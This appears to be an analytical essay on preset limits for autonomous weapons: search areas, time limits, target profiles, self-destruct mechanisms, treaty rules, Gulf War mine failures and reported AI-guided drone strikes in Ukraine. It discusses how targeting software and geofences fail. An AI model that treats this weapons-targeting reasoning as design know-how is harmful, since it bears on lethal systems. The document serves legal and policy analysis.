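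When a munition's time limit runs out, it still has to be destroyed or disabled. The mines protocol, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), defines three ways to do this. Self-destruction destroys the munition automatically. Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable but leaves it intact. Self-deactivation disables it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently. This is slow, but it is a good back-up because a battery runs down whether or not the timer works.

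### Targets and numbers

A commander can narrow the target profile, for instance by allowing attacks only on the three types of vehicle that intelligence has reported in the area. Designers can also require a second sensor to confirm the camera's identification. Suppose the camera misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks, and a radar that measures their size rejects three quarters of those. The error rate falls to 0.25%. If the radar also rejects a tenth of the real tanks that the camera recognises, the share of tanks found falls from 95% to about 86%. Testers have to measure the radar's performance on the particular vehicles that the camera misidentifies, because both sensors might well mistake a combine harvester for a tank.

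The kind of object on the list also matters legally. Boulanin and colleagues think a user may reasonably assume that everything matching the profile is a lawful target only if the profile is limited to objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and the user is reasonably certain that their status will not change during the operation. A user could not assume this about a bridge, which becomes a military objective only through its location or use. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) notes that the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Lorries would not qualify, since armies and farmers drive the same models. Tanks would, but their crews may surrender, and attacking them would then be unlawful.

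The munition in the example has one warhead, so it can attack only once. A drone that carries several bombs needs a software counter to limit its attacks. A group is harder to limit. Ten munitions can share a cap of three attacks only if they can signal each attack to one another, and jamming may prevent that. If the commander wants no more than three attacks, the reliable method is to launch only three munitions.

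A cap on the number of attacks limits how often the same fault can do harm before someone notices it, but it does not make the first attack more likely to be correct.

### Forty vehicles in two hours

Limits on area and time work mainly by reducing the number of civilian vehicles the munition meets. If p is again the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle in one encounter, the chance that N vehicles all pass safely is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is:

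1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the munition has a 1% chance, p, of attacking each civilian vehicle it meets. This is roughly the highest rate that 300 test encounters without such an attack would not rule out. If the munition meets 20 civilian vehicles an hour, it meets 40 in two hours, and the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. In fifteen minutes it meets five, and the chance is 5%.

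The result depends just as much on the traffic:

| Length of search | Farm track, 2 vehicles an hour | Example, 20 an hour | Busy road, 120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.5% | 5% | 26% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 18% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 4% | 33% | 91% |

A two-hour search over the farm track is slightly safer than the fifteen-minute search in the original example, and much safer than a fifteen-minute search over the busy road. A time limit alone therefore doesn't show how safe a search is. A rule that allowed every munition two hours would be strict in some places but dangerously loose in others.

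The location of the permitted area can matter more than its size. Suppose 16 of the 20 civilian vehicles in the area each hour use a main road along its eastern edge. Moving the eastern boundary two kilometres west removes a fifth of the area but four fifths of the civilian traffic. The munition then encounters eight civilian vehicles in two hours instead of 40, and the chance of a wrongful engagement falls from 33% to about 8%. But tanks may also use the main road, and the munition could no longer engage them there.

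Developers could get the same reduction as the fifteen-minute limit by improving the recogniser, but they would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800 to bring the two-hour risk down to 5%. Under the rule of three, testers would need about 2,400 encounters without a mistake to show this, whereas a commander can shorten the search that same morning without new tests.

### What the formula assumes

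The 33% figure assumes that there are no tanks in the box to end the search early. If the munition also met an average of one tank an hour and recognised 95% of them, about 74% of two-hour missions would end with an attack on a tank, 16% with an attack on a civilian vehicle and 10% with no attack. So the munition is most dangerous to civilians when the intelligence behind the mission was wrong, because it keeps searching among civilian vehicles until it attacks one or runs out of time.

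The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but the conditions that make the recogniser mistake one tractor will often make it mistake the next. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% on nine days in ten and 9.1% on the tenth, when there is low sun on wet ground, so that it averages 1%. Over 40 encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 4% on a normal day and 98% on a bad one, or about 13% on average.

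This average is well below 33%, but correlated errors concentrate the harm on bad days. If the commander sent ten munitions on a bad day and each met 40 civilian vehicles and no tanks, nearly all ten would attack civilians. A cap on the number of attacks is most useful against this kind of failure, because it applies even if nobody has discovered the cause. The fifteen-minute limit helps less, since five encounters on a bad day still carry a 38% risk. It would be better not to launch in low sun at all, but the commander can only choose that if testers have found and recorded the weakness.

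The traffic figure is also an estimate. If the staff expect 20 vehicles an hour but a village wedding brings more, the calculation will already be wrong when the munition arrives.

### Keeping the picture fresh

The limits are more useful together than separately because each makes the others easier to rely on. The boundary of the box determines which terrain and roads the munition will meet, a short period determines the light and weather, and a narrow target list reduces the number of civilian vehicles that resemble a target. With all three set, the staff can check whether the whole mission lies inside the operating envelope and make a reasonable estimate of the traffic. Without a time limit, they would have to allow for night, fog and later changes on the roads.

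A time limit also keeps the commander's information from getting too old. Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs the box an hour before launch, and the munition takes half an hour to get there. By the end of a two-hour search, the munition would be attacking using a picture three and a half hours old. A fifteen-minute search would halve that maximum age to an hour and three quarters. The remaining hour and a half passes before the search begins, so reducing it would require later photographs or a launcher closer to the box.

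Short missions do not reduce the total risk if the army simply flies more of them. Eight searches of fifteen minutes would encounter the same 40 civilian vehicles as one search of two hours, and the chance of at least one wrongful engagement would still be 33%. Splitting the mission helps mainly if staff check the area again between searches. Suppose 30 of the 40 vehicles pass during two of the eight periods, when people drive to and from a market. If the staff notice this and cancel those two searches, the munitions encounter only ten civilian vehicles and the risk falls to about 10%, while the army keeps three quarters of its search time.

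### How much can one attack cover?

International humanitarian law sets no maximum area or duration for an attack. It requires people to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack, so how broadly "an attack" is defined determines how often somebody has to make a judgement. If a two-hour search counts as one attack, one judgement covers all of it.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that a weapon should not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They worry that autonomy will stretch the idea of an attack until a weapon's search of a whole province counts as one. The commander would then know so little about any particular place that they could barely predict the outcome, if at all. They accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects,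 but how close together these must be in space and time remains partly open.

A larger version of the example shows why they are worried. Suppose a commander sends 100 munitions to search an area of 100 km by 100 km for 24 hours, with the same traffic density as before. Each munition meets 480 civilian vehicles. If there were no tanks, each munition would have a 99% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. The commander could still estimate the expected civilian deaths and compare them with the expected military advantage for the whole operation, but this would be a judgement about averages. Nobody would have considered whether there was a school beside a particular road, or whether destroying one more tank there was worth the danger to the people nearby.

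How much one legal judgement must cover also depends on where an attack begins, which is disputed. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point to the 1996 mines protocol, which defines indiscriminate use as a kind of "placement". The nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is activation, which suggests that the attack begins then. They allow a possible exception for a weapon activated far away that starts searching only on arrival. The attack could end when the weapon stops searching, uses up its munitions or is switched off. If a user changes the target profile during an attack, that may start a new attack, which presumably needs a new legal judgement.

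The United States took a looser position in 2019. It told the GGE that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon might not be an attack. This makes sense for an artillery barrage, where nobody reconsiders the law before each shell. But it could let a commander treat many launches of weapons that find their own targets as parts of one attack, stretching the definition of an attack in the way Roff and Moyes want to prevent.

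Additional Protocol I and the mines protocol both prohibit an attacker from treating several clearly separated and distinct military objectives as a single objective when they are in a town, a village or another area with a similar concentration of civilians. A munition searching for one column of tanks on a country road seems compatible with this rule. A munition sent to find any tank in three villages is much harder to justify. However, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac say states still need to discuss whether the rule prevents a weapon from attacking distinct targets in one mission without further authorisation.

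A geofence limits where a weapon can operate, but it doesn't make a tractor inside that area a military objective. Some states presume that anyone or anything inside a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a kill box, is a legitimate target. Other states and many campaigners reject this.

One practical test of whether a single approval is enough is whether the commander would give the same answer for every part of the area and period. If the commander would approve a search of the fields but not the village, or at dawn but not once the market opens, then approving the whole mission at once skips the judgement the law requires. The staff should split the mission into parts that each get a single answer.

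### One hour, 30 days and 120 days

For more than a century, states have put time limits on weapons that nobody is watching. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, reproduced by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss.

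The rule for anchored mines that stay in place is weaker. States at war promise only "to do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, which the convention doesn't specify. States whose mines did not yet meet the requirements promised to convert them as soon as possible. The convention applies only if every state fighting in a war is a party to it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, the convention has therefore never strictly applied in any war, and it doesn't cover modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise. The article concludes that the convention has nevertheless influenced customary law.

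The Hague rule's one-hour limit starts when a person loses control of the weapon. A munition's timer could likewise start when its radio link or satellite signal fails. The commander would then get the full two hours only if the munition kept working as planned.

The 1996 protocol added reliability requirements for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and for those placed by hand outside a fenced, marked and monitored area. At least 90% must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still be active after 120 days, according to an explanatory memorandum on the treaty in Inforlex, a Polish legal database.

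If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to ten may still work after 120. To get from 1,000 to ten, the back-up has to disable 99% of the mines that failed to self-destruct. Designers can only expect this if the two mechanisms fail for different reasons, so a battery that goes flat is a better back-up than a second timer of the same design.

The protocol is less strict about anti-vehicle mines, which are closer to the munition in the example. When mines other than anti-personnel ones are dropped from aircraft or delivered by artillery, the protocol requires self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and it allows self-neutralisation in place of self-destruction. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, describes both mechanisms as mandatory for mines delivered in these ways.

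The protocol also combines limits, much like the munition's box and timer. Soldiers may use some mines without a fence for up to 72 hours if the mines throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees and are right beside the unit that placed them. Soldiers must also monitor the area to keep civilians out.

The protocol also shows why a limit built into the weapon can be more useful than one that depends on soldiers staying in place. Under the protocol, an army forced out of a minefield by an enemy attack does not have to guard or clear it for as long as it is kept out, but a self-destruct timer keeps running regardless of who holds the ground. The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 107 parties to the protocol as of July 2025. A separate treaty in 1997 banned anti-personnel mines outright for its parties.

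The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, with a few exceptions. The text published by the Parliament of Australia exempts weapons designed to avoid both indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger of unexploded submunitions. To qualify, a munition has to meet all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
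- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A submunition that detects and engages a target by itself fits the broad definition of an autonomous weapon. In effect, the convention exempts a small autonomous weapon if its makers limit the number of attacks and build in two ways for it to become harmless. But the exemption does not set a maximum search area, a time limit or a required reliability for the self-destruct mechanism.

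None of these treaties would directly regulate the munition in the example, which is neither a mine placed on the ground nor a container of submunitions. Their figures are still a useful benchmark for munitions that find no target and come down unexploded. For someone in a civilian vehicle, the treaties' biggest gap is that none of them limits how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. The 1996 figures cover only how reliably a mine stops working, so a mine that destroys a bus on its first day can still meet them.

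### A ship's gun and a search over land

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that can fire automatically at missiles that get past the ship's other defences. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note that some states have already explained how such guns can comply with the law. Both the gun and the munition select and attack targets without a person approving each one, but the limits on the gun are far tighter.

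Suppose the gun reaches two kilometres. It covers about 13 square kilometres around the ship, compared with 100 for the munition. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses those two kilometres in less than seven seconds, so the crew hardly has time to approve each shot. But they can decide beforehand when the gun should be in automatic mode, turning it on when they expect an attack and off when a civilian ferry approaches. They can also warn ships and aircraft away by radio and watch on radar whether they leave.

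The gun's target profile also helps. Very few civilian objects fly fast and low, straight at a warship, whereas an unusual tractor can resemble the munition's target. In the formula, N for the gun is usually close to zero, so even a gun with a mediocre recogniser would rarely have a civilian object to shoot at.

These advantages come from how and where the crew uses the gun. If the ship were in a harbour next to an airport, N would be much higher. A friendly helicopter returning to the ship also flies towards it, so direction alone is a poor profile. Rounds that miss travel well past two kilometres, so the area in danger is larger than the area in which the gun picks its targets.

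A commander can give the munition some of the same advantages. If a reconnaissance drone has just seen a column of tanks, the commander can draw a 2 km by 2 km box around the column and allow fifteen minutes. With two civilian vehicles an hour in that box, the risk of a wrongful engagement would be about 0.5%, compared with 33% for the original mission. But a column driving at 30 km an hour crosses 2 km in four minutes, so if the munition takes half an hour to arrive, the tanks will probably have left.

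## How well have preset limits worked in war?

A limit that a commander sets before launch can fail in three ways. It may not work, as when a timer breaks or a weapon miscalculates its position. It may work as designed, but people may move into the area after the commander has drawn the boundary. Or the commander may set it so wide that it permits the harm it was meant to prevent. These failures need different remedies, since a better timer does not protect people inside a badly drawn boundary. The public evidence is limited, and the best of it is about mines that American forces used in 1991.

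### Self-destructing mines in Kuwait

A self-destructing mine has a preset time limit and no one supervising it. American forces reported using 117,634 of them in the Gulf War. Nearly all were Gators, a mixture of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines that aircraft scatter from cluster bombs. Each mine had a timer that should have destroyed it after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer failed, the battery should have run flat within 120 days and left the mine inoperable.

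The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99%. It had good evidence, because testers had laid almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground over 14 years and found none still live afterwards. By the rule of three, zero failures in that many mines implies a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, better than the 1 in 10,000 the Pentagon claimed.

After the war, Kuwait paid an American contractor, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the congressional auditors at GAO, compared CMS's count of dud mines with the Pentagon's claim that the mines were 99.99% reliable. At that rate, the roughly 118,000 mines used should have left 12 duds across the whole theatre of war, but CMS reported 1,977 in its sector alone.

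The Department of Defense objected that the auditors had relied on assertion and speculation. It also suggested that CMS might have misidentified some of what it found, and it had a point about one artillery-fired anti-tank mine. CMS reported 746 duds of that type, although American forces had recorded firing only 432. But the department offered no alternative count, and its programme manager for mines had visited the clearance and thought CMS's records thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid CMS by the area it cleared, so the company had nothing to gain from inflating the number of duds.

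CMS found 1,046 dud Gator mines, about 90 times the number that the Pentagon's figure of 1 failure in 10,000 implies for the entire war. Some experts wondered whether American forces had dropped more mines than they recorded. That cannot be the whole explanation, because at that failure rate aircraft would have had to drop more than ten million Gators to leave 1,046 duds, and the forces took only 2.2 million mines of all types to the region.

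If the count is right, at least 0.9% of the Gators failed. The share was probably higher, because the count covers only one of Kuwait's seven sectors and nobody has published counts for the others or for Iraq. If all seven sectors had held the same number, the share would be about 6%, not counting Iraq. So the time limit probably worked on most of the mines, perhaps well enough to meet the 90% that the 1996 protocol later required of some types, but the mines failed far more often than the Pentagon said.

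Other American figures, most of which GAO collected, also differ from the proving-ground result:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines | None left live |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended |
| Army study of the artillery-fired anti-tank mine, 2000 | Over 7% duds with short timers, over 10% with long ones |
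| Test of 564 Volcano mines | 66 failed in some way, one of them as a hazardous dud |
| Gators in one Kuwaiti sector | At least 0.9% of all those dropped in the war |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. A mine that never armed counts as a dud but is less dangerous than one that armed and then failed to destroy itself. Human Rights Watch cites court documents with a much worse figure for another self-destructing type, the Modular Pack Mine System, in which 40% of the anti-personnel mines were hazardous duds. That figure came from a troubled production programme, so it is a poor guide to the Gator.

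Different terrain is the most likely reason that the self-destructing mines failed more often in Kuwait than at the proving ground. According to Army manuals, such mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5% and 15% of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. In Kuwait, the wind also buried mines that had landed on the surface. The 67,000 tests were a more than large enough sample, but they established a failure rate only for conditions like those at the proving ground. Distribution shift can therefore affect a simple timer as well as a target recogniser.

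The back-up also had limits, because a flat battery disables a mine's fuze but leaves the explosive in place. CMS staff believed that Gators had gone off with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and guessed that desert heat was the cause. Every American self-destructing mine since 1970 has used the same design for both mechanisms, so one fault could affect many types.

Disposal teams do not rely on the timer alone. They wait 22 days before approaching a Gator dud, which is the longest timer setting plus a margin of about half, and then normally blow it up from a distance. A commander could likewise assume that an overdue loitering munition's warhead is live for some time after the timer should have disarmed it.

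### Soldiers in their own minefields

Mines that worked properly also endangered American troops. According to an Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them. During the ground offensive, units manoeuvred through Gator minefields that nobody had told them about. Another document described the mines' locations and timer settings as "next to impossible to obtain and pass" to ground commanders.

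In these cases, conditions in the area changed while the limit was in force. A 15-day timer may have been reasonable for a stretch of desert that only Iraqis were using, but it was far too long once American troops were advancing through it. The timer could not adjust to the advance, and the people who knew its setting were in a different service from the people who needed to know it.

GAO found that the services attributed no American casualties to American mines. But the services could not identify the mines or unexploded munitions that caused 142 casualties, so some of those weapons may have been American.

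The munition that searches a 10 km by 10 km box for two hours could create the same problem on a smaller scale. If a friendly convoy took a wrong turn and entered the box after an hour, the two-hour limit would protect it only if its commander knew when the limit ended. Planners therefore need to send the boundary and the finishing time to every unit that might come near, and to have a procedure for units that don't receive the message.

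### Jamming and the position of the box

A geofence depends on a weapon's estimate of its own position, and the war in Ukraine has shown how vulnerable that estimate can be. Russian jamming made some satellite-guided American weapons, such as the Excalibur artillery shell, much less accurate. A navigation error makes such a shell miss the coordinates a person chose. The same error is worse in a munition that searches for targets, because it moves the whole search area.

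Position errors matter most when the search box is small. If the munition calculates its position as 500 metres west of where it really is, it will search an area 500 metres too far east. For a box 10 km across, 5% of the area searched would then fall outside the intended boundary. For a box 2 km across, 25% would, and an error of 2 km would put the entire search area outside the boundary.

Shrinking the box as the possible position error grows works poorly when the box is small. If the error again grows by one kilometre an hour, a 2 km by 2 km box shrinks to 1 km by 1 km, a quarter of its original area, after half an hour without a satellite signal, and to nothing after an hour. A commander who draws a small box to avoid civilian traffic therefore needs better navigation than one who draws a large box.

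A weapon can navigate without satellites by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. The software finds the stored picture that best matches the view and uses its position to correct the drift of the inertial sensors. This method needs no radio signal that an enemy could jam. Ukrainian companies already field drones that can hold their course under electronic attack, according to the newsletter writer craigssmith in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. Ukrainian investigators have also found stored terrain images in a Russian drone.

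Picture matching can also fail, because snow, smoke or shelling can make the ground look unlike the stored picture, and one ploughed field looks much like another. A wrong match is as dangerous as a false satellite signal. The munition uses the same camera to recognise targets, so a snowfall could disrupt both the choice of target and the boundary that should contain a bad choice. Because both controls depend on one sensor, they give less protection than they appear to.

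All of this is inferred from how the systems work. There appears to be no publicly documented case of jamming causing an autonomous weapon to attack outside its geofence, or of a geofence preventing a wrongful engagement.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In one Ukrainian test, the choice of area was almost the only human control. New Scientist first reported the test on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said that ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut, switched to an AI setting called "Terminator mode", and attacked what they found.

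Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. At least two Russian soldiers died, and Toggweiler writes in *Ukraine* that the drones also destroyed a lorry.

AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The drones had no radio link and sent back no video, so nobody could watch or veto an attack. craigssmith describes the area as geofenced, but Kokhanovskyy's quoted words refer only to "this particular area". The software may have enforced a boundary, or the operators may have aimed the drones at a stretch of the front and relied on the drones' short range.

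The argument for such a loose limit is that the drones would encounter almost no civilians, as with a ship's gun on the open sea. This may be a reasonable estimate on some parts of the front, at least for a few minutes.

Even an area with no civilians may contain medics, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender, all of whom the law protects. An order to attack everything the software recognises makes no exception for them. Going by Kokhanovskyy's description, the operators set the limit too wide, even if everyone the drones killed was a lawful target.

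The evidence is weak. It comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in the reputation of his drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats his account as the manufacturer's confirmation, but it is not independent. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Ukraine's official position rules out letting AI make the final decision to attack, which makes his account slightly more credible, since he was describing something his government says it does not do. The drones sent no video, so the report of two deaths must rest on some other observation.

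A test of ten drones can prove little about safety. Even if each drone attacked once and hit a lawful target, which nobody has shown, the rate of wrongful engagements could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper bound for ten trials). Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the test.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that AI had guided the drone. Meduza's summary of that investigation, *NYT* (2026), gives the reasons Ukrainian officials and drone experts offered for that conclusion.

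On their account, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. The drone stays on course by comparing the ground with stored images. As it approaches, its software looks for a kind of object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank, and the drone dives on it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using such a system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

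The parts of this account are not equally well established:

| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody steered the drone | It had no antenna for an operator's signals, and none of the six or so drones in its group was transmitting | The findings come from Ukrainian investigators |
| These drones carry a computer that can run AI | Reporters photographed a module in each of two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it was a Jetson Orin | The wrecks were of other drones, not the one that killed the three people |
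| Software chose the final target | Investigators read unencrypted code that they said showed the types of target | Outsiders depend on Ukraine's description of the code |

The third claim matters most. A cruise missile can fly to stored coordinates without anyone steering it, and a small computer might only match pictures of the terrain. Only the code distinguishes a drone that selects a target from one that flies to a fixed point. NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) therefore presents the drone's autonomy as Ukraine's conclusion. This is plausible, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the attack looks.

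The origin of the software is unknown. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted a Russian group that was using its Claude models to try to develop an autonomous swarm of attack drones (The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026). No public evidence links this group to the Zaporizhzhia drone.

If Ukraine's account is right, the operators had set quite narrow limits. They chose one petrol station, one kind of object and one warhead, whereas the limits for the munition in the example were 100 square kilometres and any armoured vehicle. Three civilians still died when the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station. NTB reports that it hit a wall and that the debris killed them. Misidentification by the recogniser apparently did not cause the deaths.

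The formula for the risk of a wrongful engagement includes only objects that the recogniser might mistake for a target, so it leaves out accidents in which a weapon crashes on the way there. Planners also have to estimate how often weapons crash and who is likely to be nearby, because in a city there are usually people close to the crash site.

Although the limit covered only one site, it was too wide because it allowed an attack where even a small navigation error could kill passers-by. The choice of target may also have been unlawful. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use or location makes it a military objective, and software that recognises propane tanks cannot determine whether a particular tank supplies an army. If this tank did not, no geofence or timer could have made the attack lawful.

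*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that it is hard to say who intended the deaths because the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. That is true of the final seconds, but the operators also selected a petrol station in a city, and they could foresee that people might be close by without knowing what the software would do there.

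### What outsiders cannot find out

Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, but nobody outside the Russian armed forces knows how many it has launched. If the drone that killed three people was one of ten, 10% of the flights killed civilians; if it was one of 1,000, 0.1% did. The deaths show that this kind of accident can happen, but its rate can't be calculated without the number of flights.

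Cases in which limits held are even harder to find. Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Perhaps the limits there are good, or perhaps the tests are few or the deaths went unreported. When a geofence stops a munition from hitting a tractor, journalists have no wreckage or victim to find, so the public cases are mostly failures. Armed forces also have reasons to hide their failures. The first bias makes limits look less effective than they are, the second makes them look more effective, and nobody can say which is larger.

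Even a well-documented strike can be impossible to classify without knowing what the attacker planned. On 28 February 2026, three missiles exploded over the Iranian city of Lamerd, one above a sports complex and two above residential districts. Iranian officials say the missiles killed at least 21 civilians. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, mapped the damage and found that people died up to 50 metres from the explosions (Frankel, 2026, *New US missile appears to have killed Iranian civilians*).

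Six weapons experts thought the missiles were American Precision Strike Missiles. The United States denies attacking the city, and the intended target is unknown. A Revolutionary Guard compound nearby showed no damage.

The craters would look the same under three different explanations. The attackers may have aimed at the compound and missed because the guidance failed. They may have aimed at the sports complex because of old intelligence, in which case the area had changed. Or they may have known what was there and accepted the danger to the people around it, in which case they set the limit too wide. No published account describes these weapons as autonomous, but the explanations would be just as hard to tell apart if they had been.

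The strike on the school in Minab that day is a little easier to classify, but only because people briefed on the preliminary findings told reporters that they pointed to old intelligence. If they were right, it was a case of outdated information about an area. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) reports that the full story was still unknown four months later.

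Access to military files would help, but the mines show that it might not be enough. The American services cooperated with GAO, but it still found that many Gulf War records were lost, destroyed, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven years after the war, the Pentagon could not explain why nearly 2,000 mines had failed to self-destruct.

To measure how well a limit works, an investigator would need the boundary, time limit and target profile that the commander set, and a log of where the weapon went, what it recognised and what it rejected. A loitering munition usually destroys its log when it strikes a target. It could transmit the log before it dives, but jamming may block the signal, and transmitting makes the munition easier to detect.

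Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and says that nobody can verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. The Zaporizhzhia investigation suggests that this is too pessimistic, because some of the Russian drones failed to explode and Ukrainian experts could read the unencrypted images and code stored on a module. Unless such data is encrypted, an enemy who recovers the wreckage may learn more about an autonomous weapon's limits than the public of the country that launched it.

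## What does a person add by intervening during an attack?

Someone who can watch an attack and stop it can respond when friendly troops move in, which the timers on the American mines in Kuwait could not do. Suppose the army gives the munition in the 10 km by 10 km box a video link and an operator a button to call off its attack. An hour into the search, the operator may know things that the commander could not have known at launch.

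### What can change after launch

A person who can intervene during an attack can respond to changes that better target recognition would not address. For example, a munition may correctly recognise a tank beside a road that was empty in the morning's photographs, and a school bus may then turn onto that road. The children on board increase the expected civilian harm, and an operator who sees the bus can delay the strike until it has passed. The commander may also hear by telephone about something the camera does not show, such as ambulances that are about to cross the attack area. Without a communications link to the munition, the commander cannot use that warning to stop the strike.

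A tank's crew may climb out with their hands up during an attack. In an October 2025 position paper, the ICRC notes that a fighter's status can change within seconds and that no single gesture counts as surrender everywhere. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get help. People misread these signs too, but they can use context, such as knowing that two other crews in the same column surrendered ten minutes earlier.

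The problem is worst for weapons that target people directly. The ICRC thinks an army might violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors if it used these weapons in swarms and they could not recognise surrender or wounds. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 2026) called for a specific prohibition on such weapons.

An object can also stop being a lawful target. If an army requisitions a civilian lorry to carry soldiers to the front, the lorry is a military objective only while it is used that way. A tank's status is more stable, but an operator might see that it has already burnt out or that friendly troops have captured it.

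A person can also stop a weapon that is not working as intended. In the earlier calculation for a bad day, with low sun on wet ground, nearly all of ten munitions would attack civilian vehicles. If the army launched them one after another and an operator saw the first hit a tractor, recalling the other nine would prevent almost nine more wrongful attacks.

Being able to intervene during an attack doesn't help if the person has no more information than the machine. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) recounts a scenario from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target in bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, and never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. The pilot could abort, but has no information of their own on which to base that decision.

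### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it is apparent that the target is protected or the civilian harm would be excessive. It does not specify who must act or to whom the problem must be apparent. If an operator watching the video sees a school bus, the duty clearly applies. If the munition has no link to an operator, nobody sees the bus, and lawyers disagree about whether the commander has done anything wrong.

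According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states and experts think the duty to cancel an attack indirectly requires people to supervise an autonomous weapon and keep the ability to veto its attacks, and they also cite a broader duty in the same article to take constant care to spare civilians. The ICRC argues that instructions issued beforehand cannot be sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues during an attack. It wants designers to let users monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is not feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a back-up.

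Other states reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, those practically possible in the circumstances. If attackers always had to be able to intervene, "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, might be unlawful. These states also doubt that a supervisor adds much when a fight moves at machine speed, and think automated air defences may sometimes take precautions better than people can.

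Jensen holds that commanders must keep checking until launch and accepts that nobody can recall a shell after that. But he also says that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself. These views are compatible because he does not think a human has to do the cancelling. He treats the ability to cancel as partly a design requirement, which lawyers and testers should check during the weapon's review.

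Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from a different duty, the one to verify targets. It applies to the particular object under attack, and a commander cannot verify a vehicle that nobody has found yet. So, Sari argues, the duty is still open after activation, and so is the judgement of proportionality, which depends on where the target is and who is near it. An army can meet these later duties in three ways:

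- The weapon sends its sensor data to a person, who decides. This slows the attack.
- The weapon makes the judgement itself. Current AI is not good enough to do this for proportionality.
- The weapon disengages whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This costs the army targets, and a weapon can hardly avoid every risk to civilian property.

On Sari's account, a person must take part if that is feasible and the person would verify targets more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. The law does not require human participation if the resulting delay would destroy the military advantage and the machine can verify targets well enough.

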